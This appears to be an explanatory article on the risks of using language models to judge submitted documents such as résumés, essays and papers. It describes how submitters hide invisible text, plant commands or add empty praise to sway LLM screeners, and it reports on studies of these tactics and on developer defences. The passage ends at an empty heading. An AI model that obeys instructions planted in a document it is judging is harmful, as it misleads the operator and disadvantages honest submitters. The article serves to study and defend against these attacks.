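# Risks of letting language models judge submitted documents: grading, hiring, content moderation and legal review

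## How a language model judges a document, and where the weakness lies

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given criteria and a document, it can produce a score, rank, label or summary, and organisations with more documents than their staff can read now use models to do this. An *LLM evaluator* is a system that uses an LLM in this way so that someone can make a decision on the document. The *operator* is the school, employer, platform, court or company that runs the evaluator and acts on its output, called the *verdict*. The *submitter* is the person or organisation whose document the model judges and who gains from a favourable verdict.

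The practice grew out of chatbot research, where developers needed a cheap way to tell which of two answers people would prefer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a strong model compare the answers, an approach they called "LLM-as-a-judge". Their best judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. There was little conflict of interest in that setting, however, because chatbots had produced the answers and nobody stood to gain a job or a degree from the result.

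### From file to decision

In résumé screening, for example, an applicant uploads a PDF, and the employer's system stores the file and extracts its text. The system then builds the *prompt*, the input that the model will read, by joining the employer's criteria (the job description, the scoring scale and the required answer format) to the résumé text. The model generates an answer, another program extracts the score from it, and the system uses that score to rank or reject the applicant. Other software may also process the résumé. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern screening systems typically sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and often match those fields against the job requirements by keyword or fixed rule.

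Zheng and colleagues distinguished three ways a language model can judge answers, which are comparing two answers, scoring a single answer directly, and grading an answer against a reference solution. A school that supplies a model answer uses the third method, while an employer may want a ranking of the whole applicant pool. The choice affects security because a ranking prompt can hold many résumés at once, which puts anything one applicant writes in the same input as rivals' résumés. A system that scores each résumé separately and compares the scores afterwards avoids this.

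### One stream of text

Inside the prompt, the criteria and the document form a single sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The résumé is *untrusted input*, text that the operator did not write and cannot assume to be honest. But nothing in a conventional model's design separates it from the operator's own text.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the first step of processing, when a model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. A conventional model uses the same embedding for a token whether it belongs to an instruction or to the document being judged, and must infer from context which it is. Operators can help by adding markers around the document or a sentence explaining which part is which, and models are trained to respect such cues. But the cues are also part of the input, and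 a model can misjudge them. In an earlier study, Zverev and other researchers placed an unrelated instruction in the data portion of a prompt and checked whether the model carried it out. None of the models they tested reliably kept instructions and data apart.

The weakness got its usual name, "prompt injection", in September 2022. Riley Goodside had just published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, abandoned a translation task because the passage it was translating contained instructions. A day later the programmer Simon Willison proposed the term, which had already appeared on Twitter that May. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) pointed out that developers were building prompts by joining strings of text, and compared this to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL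 injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but seven months later he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

David C (2025) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the parallel with databases can mislead. The post uses CV scoring as its example. A database handles commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction. In a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so every defence has to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider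 can induce to use its authority on the outsider's behalf. Even if an evaluator can only award marks, submitters have a reason to exploit it, because they want a good mark.

Telephone engineers faced the same problem decades earlier, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. The network carried its control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so people could exploit it by whistling the right tones. In the 1980s a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Zverev and colleagues are trying to give language models a rough equivalent by marking each token's role in its embedding. In their tests, this made injections succeed less often but did not stop them all.

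*Prompt injection* in a submitted document is text put there to change what a model does with the document. Security writers call it "indirect" when, as here, the author of the text can't access the system directly and relies on someone else to feed the document in.

### The page and the extracted text

The text a model receives from a résumé may differ from what a recruiter sees on the page, because a PDF file stores characters along with instructions for drawing them. *AdaParse* (2025), which describes a system for converting PDFs in bulk, distinguishes two classes of tool. Extraction tools copy the entire text layer embedded in the file. Recognition tools, such as optical character recognition (OCR), work from an image of the page, which is closer to what a person sees.

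Many mismatches between the page and the extracted text are accidents. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) explains, in connection with automated grading, that PDF text follows coordinates on the page instead of reading order. A two-column layout can therefore come out jumbled. A scanned essay may contain no text until someone runs OCR on it. Formatting disappears too. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) examined 126 cases in which formatting such as highlighting or strikethrough mattered. Plain extraction located the relevant words in 107 of them and recovered the formatting in none. A sentence that its author has struck out therefore reaches the model as ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues also found watermark fragments left by conversion software, and decorative template elements, in résumés whose owners had apparently not attempted any manipulation. A mismatch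 by itself is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

However, a dishonest submitter can add text to the file that the model reads but a person cannot see. The model and the recruiter then judge different documents, though the recruiter is likely to assume they are the same. Some systems give the model both the extracted text and an image of each page. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, its Claude models receive PDFs this way, so the model at least has the evidence of a mismatch. A *document check* compares the two versions in a separate step before evaluation.

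### Three ways to move a verdict without merit

*Instruction injection* places a command to the model in a document. It works only if the model treats that text as an instruction. It doesn't work on a keyword filter, the older kind of screening software that looks for required terms, because the filter can't follow commands.

In *data injection*, the submitter hides content in the document, such as a list of skills, that adds false or unseen evidence but contains no command. The model can weigh the evidence exactly as the operator asked and still reach the wrong verdict. Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not prevent this, since the added text is data. Data injection also misleads keyword filters and seems to have begun with them. Zhang and colleagues found hidden skills and job-related text in résumés from 2019, before LLM screening was common, and this kind accounts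 for more than 90% of the hidden injections they detected. It differs from ordinary lying because it is concealed. An interviewer can ask about a false claim on the visible page, but has no reason to ask about one that never appeared there.

The third way, *empty self-promotion*, is visible praise of the submitter that adds no new facts but may still make the verdict more favorable. It can work without the model obeying an instruction. A filter that looks for named skills would ignore a general compliment, which contains none. Any effect comes from the model's overall impression of the document, and operators prefer LLMs to keyword filters in large part because LLMs can form such an impression.

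Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, compared the effects of praise and commands, counting both as prompt injection. They gave a model ten résumés of equal quality for a technical support job and added one sentence to one of them. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, a sentence of praise raised the résumé by an average of 4.2 places and a command raised it by 4.1. With OpenAI's older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, praise raised it by only 0.6 of a place and a command by 2.4. Resistance to one therefore does not imply resistance to the other. The test favours the manipulator because almost any extra sentence can break a tie between equal candidates, so the size of these gains should not be assumed to hold for a real applicant pool.

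*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) reports a smaller result of the same sort from academic reviewing. An LLM-based system reviewed a paper five times with exaggerated, unsupported praise inserted into key sections and five times without it, and gave higher scores to the version with the praise.

### Ordinary error and bias

A model can also reach a wrong verdict when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Zheng and colleagues documented several such failures early on. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. Two weaker judges preferred answers padded with repetition 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials, including one to an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference solution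 cut the failures to 3. Today's models are far stronger, but the mathematics result is relevant to documents of all kinds because it shows that seeing somebody else's answer can lead a model to misjudge something it could work out for itself.

Honest differences in presentation can change an outcome. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, built 102 synthetic candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's record in several ways: wordier, in paragraphs, polished by AI, or jumbled as if by text extraction. In pairs where one candidate was designed to be stronger, the best of the small open models they tested put that candidate first 78% of the time. It also changed 29.6% of its pairwise decisions when only the presentation changed, though some of those changes corrected a mistake. Two keyword-based scorers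 changed 4% and 5% of their decisions, but the comparison favors them because the rewritten résumés kept, by design, many of the phrases they search for.

Errors like these affect people who did nothing to cause them. An operator can estimate the size of these errors in advance from sample documents and can sometimes average them out. For example, Zheng and colleagues addressed the effect of order by running each comparison in both orders. Manipulation is harder to measure because the submitter chooses the direction of the error and can change tactics once the operator reacts.

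The two overlap when a bias concerns something the submitter controls. An applicant can exploit a preference for confident prose, but not a preference for whichever résumé comes first. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, rewrote 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, to sound more confident or more hesitant without changing the content, and gave the versions to six LLM reviewers. All six more often gave the higher score to the confident version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers, and only the hesitant version of 2.8%. Rewrites that suggested a native or non-native writer of English made little difference.

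The gap between the confident and hesitant versions, though, overstates what an author could gain by sounding confident. The confident versions scored significantly higher than the original papers with only two of the six reviewers. Much of the effect is a penalty for caution. The hesitant versions contained about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals, and adding hedges to the confident text lowered scores in all three models tested this way. Still, an author who learns of the penalty can avoid it by rewording alone, without breaking any rule or adding evidence, and it then becomes hard to tell the model's bias from the author's empty self-promotion.

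### Four conditions

The exposure to manipulation depends less on the subject of the document than on the arrangement around it. Four conditions make up that arrangement:

1. The submitter writes the input.
2. The submitter gains from the verdict.
3. The model reads the submitter's text directly.
4. The verdict carries weight before anyone checks it.

The risk shrinks if any one of these conditions is missing. A multiple-choice answer sheet doesn't meet the third, because a program can count the marks without reading any prose. Having a model summarise an encyclopaedia article for private use doesn't meet the second, unless the article's author had an interest in the summary. *Human review* means that a person examines the document or the verdict before the decision takes effect. The fourth condition is a matter of degree, because an operator can have human review for some documents and not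 for others. If a recruiter receives 500 applications and reads the 20 that the model ranked highest, a person has looked at everyone who gets an interview, but the model alone has rejected the other 480.

The table sets out typical arrangements in seven fields. Practice varies a good deal within each of them.

| Field | Submitter | Document | Verdict | Who else reads the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
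| Grading | Student | Essay, short answer | Mark, feedback | The teacher, in full, by sample or on appeal |
| Hiring | Applicant | Résumé, cover letter | Score, rank, shortlist | A recruiter, mainly for shortlisted applicants |
| Peer review | Author | Manuscript | Rating, written review | Human reviewers and the editor or area chair |
| Moderation | User or advertiser | Post, listing, advertisement | Allow, restrict or remove | The public once it appears; a moderator after a report or appeal |
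| Courts | Party or lawyer | Filing, exhibit, disclosed file | Summary, relevance label | The opposing side; the judge or court staff |
| Finance | Borrower, insurance claimant or company | Application, claim, annual report | Risk score, summary, recommendation | An underwriter or claims handler; for public reports, auditors and other investors |
| Medicine | Patient, clinic or supplier | Symptom report, referral, payment claim | Urgency level, summary, coverage recommendation | The treating clinician; an insurer's reviewer in disputed cases |

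The fields differ most in the last column. A litigant's opponent receives the filing and has a strong reason to read it closely. But an applicant's rivals never see the résumé, and if the model wrongly ranks an honest candidate near the bottom, that application may well go unread.

Peer review is somewhere in between, since several people receive each paper but any of them may hand it to a model. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, assigned its 2026 reviewers to different policies on LLM use. The accompanying survey, in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), included a question on whether the conference should try out fully automated, clearly labelled reviews alongside the human ones. Adding such a review would not reduce the number of human readers, but a paper loses one when a reviewer quietly pastes it into a chatbot and submits the output.

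## Three views of the problem

Security specialists, AI companies and critics of automated judgment disagree about what kind of problem manipulated documents pose, though their positions overlap. Some security specialists see a flaw built into language models that no operator should expect to remove, so they advise keeping the decision away from the model. The companies that make the models see a permanent but manageable security problem, similar to spam for email providers, and advise defending the model. Some recruiters, teachers and researchers blame the institutions that let a model do the judging, and ask whether it should be judging at all.

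### A flaw built into the model

The comparison with databases makes the case most clearly. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up an order by name, and a careless programmer pastes whatever they type into the middle of a command in SQL, the usual database language. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then change the command. A *parameterised query* prevents this by sending the command and the name separately. The program first sends the command with a blank for the name. It supplies the name only after the database has interpreted the command, so the database searches for whatever the visitor typed as a name, even if it contains SQL.

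A language model has no separate stage in which the operator's criteria are fixed before the résumé arrives, because each new word of its answer depends on everything in the prompt. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. Existing defences make attacks less likely to succeed, but a residual risk remains whatever precautions are taken. If an organisation can't tolerate that risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool. The post also warns readers to beware of any product whose seller promises to stop the attacks outright.

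An operator can still limit what a misled model can do. David C recommends ordinary software rules that constrain the system regardless of the model's output. He also passes on a principle from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The post's example is an email assistant. The principle would be severe in hiring, because applicants have no authority to shortlist themselves. A score that a model produced from an applicant's own words should therefore not be enough to shortlist them unless something outside the model confirms it.

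Flanagan (2026) reaches much the same conclusion in *Resume Screening Was Never Built to Be a Trust Boundary*. Because candidates write and control their résumés, Flanagan argues, employers should use them only for a first cut and base the real decision on structured interviews, in which trained interviewers ask everyone the same questions. Flanagan writes for SocialTalent, which trains hiring teams and so stands to gain from this advice.

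The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes the broadest claim, writing in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) that any AI that may encounter untrusted input is vulnerable. Schneier and Raghavan offer an explanation in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a meal and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses because they know who is asking and what is normal in the job, and they can fetch a manager if something seems off. A language model, they argue, reduces all this context to similarity between pieces of text. They add that flattery and false urgency that wouldn't fool a child work on language models. In a submitted document, that flattery is empty self-promotion.

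In their essay, Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but they also write that nobody knows how much of it is inherent in LLMs, how much comes from the way developers train them, or whether a model could be immune to it. The second, more cautious claim is easier to defend and is enough for their purpose, since operators have to choose among the models that exist.

Falling attack rates don't reassure people who hold this view. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of test attacks on an early browser tool from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison (2025) called the lower figure "catastrophic" in the absence of complete protection. The argument is that attackers look for inputs that work instead of sampling at random. An evaluator that misjudges one résumé in a hundred by chance does limited harm, which could fall on anybody, but a trick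 that fools it every time will spread among applicants.

### A security problem to manage

The developers argue that the risk of prompt injection can become small enough to live with, even if nobody can prove that it is zero. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's AI-driven web browser, compares prompt injection to online scams and concedes that it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also says that it is not the sort of problem one solves before moving on. Google's advice to users, *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, groups it with malware and phishing. People still use email even though nobody has eliminated phishing or spam.

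OpenAI's post describes how the company tries to reduce the risk of prompt injection. OpenAI trained a language model to act as an attacker. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator returns a record of how the browser agent (a model that operates the browser on a user's behalf) would respond, and the attacker revises its attempt. Training rewards the attacker when its attacks succeed. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist those attacks and uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. The company hopes to find new attacks before outsiders do, because it can read its own model's reasoning and they cannot.

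Google runs a similar cycle. Gavish describes a catalogue of attacks collected from staff, automated tests, outside researchers and public reports. Google generates variants of each attack, retrains its defences on them, and simulates attacks with and without a given defence to measure its effect. Google DeepMind (2025) had already called for constant vigilance and several layers of defence.

There is evidence that this works. In November 2025 Anthropic described a 1% attack success rate as a "meaningful risk". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's later model Claude Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios with the product's safeguards on, although 3.7% of attacks succeeded without them. In hiring, Neil Gong, a co-author of the résumé study by Zhang and colleagues, says in Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume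 Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* that hidden text would have been completely effective against AI screeners even a few years ago. The hiring company hireEZ now runs that study's two document checks in its live service, according to studio pahoo's Japanese summary of the research, *AIをだます「就活ハック」の手口* (2026).

Most of the developers' evidence, however, concerns agents that send email or spend money, and their best defence applies only imperfectly to an evaluator. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which deceives people with plausible stories. Filters that sort incoming text into safe and malicious usually miss these attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie. OpenAI therefore tries to limit the damage when deception succeeds. It compares the agent to a customer service worker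 who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company caps the refund. Similarly, software can block an agent from sending private data to a stranger, or make it ask the user first.

Any harm an evaluator does comes from its verdicts, which are what the operator bought it to produce, so it has no separate dangerous capability to remove. The operator could instead limit what a verdict can do, which is the nearest equivalent to a refund cap. For example, a good score might move an application up the queue, but a poor score could not reject it. Somebody would then have to read the low-scoring applications, which would lose much of the saving and bring the operator close to what Flanagan and David C recommend.

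The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* also argues that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts the burden onto users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only the developer can fix the model. In document evaluation, the burden can fall on people who neither made the model nor chose to use it, such as an applicant who loses a place on a shortlist to someone with a manipulated résumé.

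### A fault in the institution

The recruiter Deepali Vyas blames employers. MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026), an extract from a column by Vyas, says that employers have built systems that reward skill at addressing machines over skill at the job, and that candidates are not to blame for responding. Flanagan reports that Sarah Franklin, chief executive of the human-resources software company Lattice, has called recruitment a "black box" to job seekers.

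*Strategic Evaluation* (2023) develops this position theoretically. Earlier research on strategic behaviour in machine learning had concentrated on how to stop the people being evaluated from gaming a system, or how to tell gaming from real improvement. The paper instead models three parties, a subject, an evaluator and society, and allows the evaluator to pursue its own interests at the others' expense. An employer might do this by leaving applications unread to save money. This approach shifts scrutiny from the applicant's tricks to the incentives behind the design of the evaluation.

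The first argument for blaming institutions is that submitters were gaming automated judges long before LLMs. The best-documented case is essay scoring. Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring systems in the 1960s, recognised that a computer could not measure good word choice directly but could count uncommon words, which better writers tend to use. Perelman writes in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that most scoring programs still worked in roughly this way half a century later, adding up weighted substitutes for quality. He compares these substitutes to a large home library, which probably belongs to a well-read person but which anybody can buy.

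In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, which produced an essay of fluent nonsense from one to three keywords. Perelman submitted the essays to a practice website for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. The site marked them with e-rater, a program belonging to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE. Of 38 scored essays, none received less than 4 out of 6 and 16 received full marks. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, so length probably helped. Perelman records in *BABEL Generator* that the program refused one further essay because it was over the word limit.

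No person read those essays. In the real GRE at the time, a trained rater also marked each essay, and if the rater and the program disagreed, a second person's mark replaced the program's, so BABEL's nonsense would presumably have failed. Perelman was more worried about milder versions of the same strategy, such as padding and memorised long words, which test-preparation companies could teach. The evidence on these is mixed. When ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms, between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman replied that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

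ETS treated BABEL as a security problem. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, built a detector that separated the nonsense from genuine essays without a mistake. On 434,656 responses from real tests, it flagged only 76, all of which human experts had already given the lowest mark or judged unscorable. Perelman argued that the detector solved a problem that did not exist, because no student could run the generator in an examination room. He also pointed out that a newer e-rater still gave the flagged essays middling to high scores. Cahill and colleagues acknowledged that BABEL was only one type of gaming, and their detector did not change the scoring method that Perelman objected to.

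Job applicants have a similar history. Studio pahoo reports that Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in roughly 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés from 2019–2023. In a post on concealed keywords, Schneier (2023) doubted that they would get anyone a job, since people would eventually notice that the applicant lacked the skills. The history supports the claim that people will try to game automated judging whatever the technology. But it doesn't rule out that LLMs have made a difference, because nobody could get a 6 from e-rater simply by telling it to award one.

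The second argument, based on fairness, is that people may owe less candour to an institution that will not read what they write. Fame Razak, a London technology consultant who added instructions for AI to a résumé, told the New York Times: "If it’s OK for them, then surely it’s OK for me." The article, reprinted in The Star as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), also quotes Tom Oliver, an applicant who saw nothing wrong with the trick because no human was reviewing the applications and he only needed a first chance. Some academics have defended hidden prompts in their papers on similar grounds. In a comment on Perelman's work, the National Education Policy Center called machine scoring "bad faith assessment" and asked what it could mean to require good-faith communication with software that would understand none of it.

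That last point was stronger against e-rater than it is against current models, which respond to what an essay says as well as to its length and vocabulary. But current models can still have irrelevant preferences. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this favoritism is independent of the candidate's quality. An applicant who suspects such a preference has some reason to adapt their application to it.

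Many forms of adaptation involve no deceit. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) describes job seekers who add key terms from an advertisement to their résumés because they expect a machine to filter them out otherwise. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) uses "gaming" only for behaviour that makes people appear more eligible than they are, and notes that a strategic response can sometimes correct an algorithm's mistake. By that definition, a qualified applicant who adds the employer's term for a skill she has is not gaming the system. A hidden command to rate the applicant highly does not correct a mistake, because it would work equally well for someone unqualified.

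The main reply to the fairness argument is that manipulation harms honest submitters. If an employer has five interview slots and a cheating applicant gets one, somebody else loses a place. That person was judged by the same unseen machine and had the same grievance. Gaming also doesn't reliably favour the weak. Perelman points out that wealthier students can buy coaching in what the program rewards, while poorer students are likely to believe the official statement that it rewards critical thinking. The reply defeats the claim that applicants are entitled to cheat, but it doesn't excuse the employer, who has, if anything, let down the honest applicants too.

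### Four questions that divide them

Holders of these views have rarely set out predictions, but their arguments imply different answers to four questions about evaluators.

| Question | If the flaw is built in | If it is a manageable security problem | If the institution is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far does submitted text move verdicts in practice? | Perhaps little on average, but someone can always find text that moves them | A lot in undefended systems, little in well-defended ones | A lot, and visible wording matters as well as hidden text |
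| Can engineering stop it? | No, it can only lower the odds | Not completely, but enough for most uses | It can stop particular tricks, and submitters will then find others |
| Does human review catch it? | Yes, if the person judges the original document independently | Often, as one layer among several | Seldom, because the institution adopted the model to avoid reading |
| Does wider adoption make it worse? | Yes, because more decisions come to rest on the flaw | Not necessarily, because developers see more attacks and can respond sooner | Yes, because more people learn to write for the machine |

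An average can mislead on the first question. A test in which most known attacks fail would reassure a developer, but it would not address Willison's concern about the attack nobody has tried yet. It would address Perelman's concern only if it also included visible padding and praise.

Almost nobody on any side of the engineering dispute expects current models to resist every attack. The remaining disagreement is over how low the attack success rate has to be, which depends on the decision being made. An error rate that a teacher could accept for practice essays might be intolerable for a final examination.

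The sharpest practical disagreement is over human review. Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* quotes Peditto, a hiring expert, who says that a recruiter still looks at the résumé of anyone the AI recommends and is free to say no. That limits what a cheat can gain, but it doesn't help applicants whom the model wrongly ranked near the bottom. Nathalia Aryani, a human-resources director whom Flanagan cites, says a hidden prompt may never matter because recruiters often stop reading once they have enough qualified candidates. But if a model sets the reading order, stopping early makes its ranking matter more.

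David C fears that adoption will repeat what happened with databases. Programmers knew about SQL injection in the 1990s, yet attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches, even though a complete cure was available in that case. OpenAI is betting that it can learn faster by using attacks seen anywhere among its users in the next round of training. That depends on somebody noticing the attack. People tend to complain about a stolen password or a strange payment, but a résumé that has fooled an evaluator looks like one from a good candidate.

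## Hiring: what applicants hide and what it changes

Hidden text stays in a résumé file, where software can find it years later, so researchers have been able to count this kind of manipulation on a large scale. Whether the text gets anybody an interview is harder to find out, and the evidence is much weaker.

### How many employers screen with AI

News reports often say that about 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank résumés, a figure The Star attributes to the World Economic Forum. It probably comes from a survey that Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. According to ITPro's *Automated hiring systems are rejecting qualified candidates*, 90% of the employers in that survey used some kind of automated system to do the first filtering or ranking. Most of them excluded people by fixed criteria, such as a gap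 in full-time employment, which doesn't require a language model.

SHRM, an American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, gives much lower figures in *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the 1,908 HR professionals it surveyed in December 2025, 39% said their organisation used AI somewhere in HR, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Even the 27% overstates the use of LLM evaluators, because it includes tasks such as scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements. AI use in HR was highest in the largest organisations, at 60%, compared with 33% in small ones. Large employers also receive more applications, so the share of applications that pass through an AI system is probably higher than the share of employers that have one.

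Surveys by companies that sell to job seekers or recruiters tend to produce higher numbers. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools. Nearly 80% of the hiring managers surveyed used AI for any purpose during recruitment, but only 19% said it screened out some candidates under rules people had set, and 6% said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. The true share may be higher than 6%, since a manager who reads only the top of a ranked list may not think of the other applicants as rejected by AI.

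### The hireEZ study

Zhang and colleagues examined two sets of real résumés from hireEZ, 196,682 in total, after the company had removed names and contact details. The recent set has 83,277 résumés from hireEZ's own matching product, about 5,000 a month from July 2024 to November 2025. The long-run set has 113,405 from several employers' applicant-tracking systems (software for storing and sorting applications) and covers July 2019 to December 2025.

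The researchers built two document checks. The rule-based check searches for text that a person could not see, and a language model then judges whether it is deliberate manipulation or a formatting accident. In the image-based check, a model compares pictures of the pages with the extracted text to identify text missing from the pictures. The main figures come from the rule-based check because it was much cheaper to run. It flagged 2,030 résumés, with 993 in the recent set (1.19%) and 1,037 in the long-run set (0.91%).

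To test how reliable these flags were, the researchers compared the two checks on the 62,029 recent résumés that both had processed. This left out about a quarter of the recent set, mainly because the image-based check timed out on unusually long documents. They then examined a sample by hand and confirmed a flag only if the text was really in the file, a person could not easily see it, and it looked like an attempt to influence screening. The last column of the table extends the sample results to each whole group.

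| Result of the two checks | Résumés | Examined by hand | Confirmed | Estimated total with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 | 517 |
| Only the rule-based check flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 | 166 |
| Only the image-based check flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 | Between 0 and about 1,800 |

### How common hidden text really is

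The first correction lowers the headline figure of 1%. The rule-based check flagged 793 résumés in this comparison, and about 683 of those flags (517 plus 166), or 86%, were right. If the check was equally accurate on the long-run set, where the researchers did no comparable validation, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés contained real manipulation, which is 0.9% of the total. The researchers call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but about one flag in seven was wrong, so the true figure could be slightly lower.

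The second correction adds 41 genuine cases that the rules had missed but the image-based check found. This raises the figure to about 724 manipulated résumés out of 62,029, or 1.2%.

Both checks may have missed some hidden text. The researchers examined 100 résumés that had passed both checks and found none. But if 1% of the passed résumés had contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would still have included none of them 37% of the time. At 3%, this would have happened about 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard the sample rules out only a miss rate above about 3%. A 3% miss rate would mean about 1,800 missed résumés, two and a half times as many as the checks found, and the true prevalence in this set could then be as high as 4%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the researchers would have had to examine about 3,000 passed résumés and find nothing.

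The two checks mostly found the same cases, which is some reason to expect a figure nearer the bottom of the range. If their misses were independent, this overlap would imply that both missed only about 13 cases. But both checks used GPT-5, so they may well miss the same kinds of cases. A prevalence a little above 1% fits the evidence best, but the study can't rule out one several times higher.

Other estimates vary widely. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles about 300 million applications a year, told the New York Times that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup, a large staffing firm, put the figure at about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI. The two companies may be counting different things. In the hireEZ study, the rules alone flagged roughly 2% of résumés, and the language model then classified about half of those as accidental.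 A firm that counted all hidden text would get a higher number, but this alone would not explain a tenfold difference.

The most alarming figure comes from a Greenhouse survey, in which 41% of American job seekers admitted using hidden text to get past AI filters (Fortune, 2025). The platforms' rates could be lower partly because they count résumés rather than people who have ever hidden text. But if everyone sends the same number of applications, those 41% would have to hide text in only about one in forty applications to produce a rate of 1%. It seems more likely that some respondents were thinking of ordinary keyword tailoring, or that the sample was unusual.

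### A falling rate and a rising count

Hidden text became more common in 2024 but had declined by late 2025, although Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that its prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. In their long-run set, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and returned to its earlier range in the second half of 2025, at 0.67%. The recent set also shows a decline, from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. A single month's figure in that set is imprecise, since 5,000 résumés yield only about 50 flags and chance alone could move the rate by a quarter of a percentage point, but the direction matches the long-run set.

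The number of manipulated résumés still rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, according to Duke University, which quotes Gong as surprised by how quickly the tactic was spreading. The researchers estimated the monthly numbers by multiplying the rate by the total number of résumés. If the number of manipulated résumés rose sevenfold while the rate fell by a third, hireEZ must have been handling roughly ten times as many résumés by the end. That growth explains the increase without applicants becoming more willing to cheat, but the increase still matters to whoever has to deal with the flagged files.

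The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection encouraged applicants to try it in 2024 and that fear of getting caught put some of them off later. They didn't test either explanation. The check may also have missed more of the later attempts.

No group of applicants stands out strongly. People with master's degrees had slightly higher rates than those with bachelor's degrees in both sets, and entry-level and executive candidates had higher rates than managers. PhD holders had the lowest rate, just under 0.6%, but that figure is based on 12 cases in all. Technology workers accounted for the most cases because there are so many of them, though their rate was close to average. Greenhouse, however, saw higher rates on its own platform for jobs in technology, cryptocurrency and cybersecurity, according to The Independent.

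Some of these applicants may not have known that their files contained hidden text. Tianlong Chen, a co-author who was hireEZ's chief AI scientist when the company collected the data, told Duke that some may have used templates that already included it. The validation established what the text looked like but not what the applicant intended.

### Hidden skills and hidden commands

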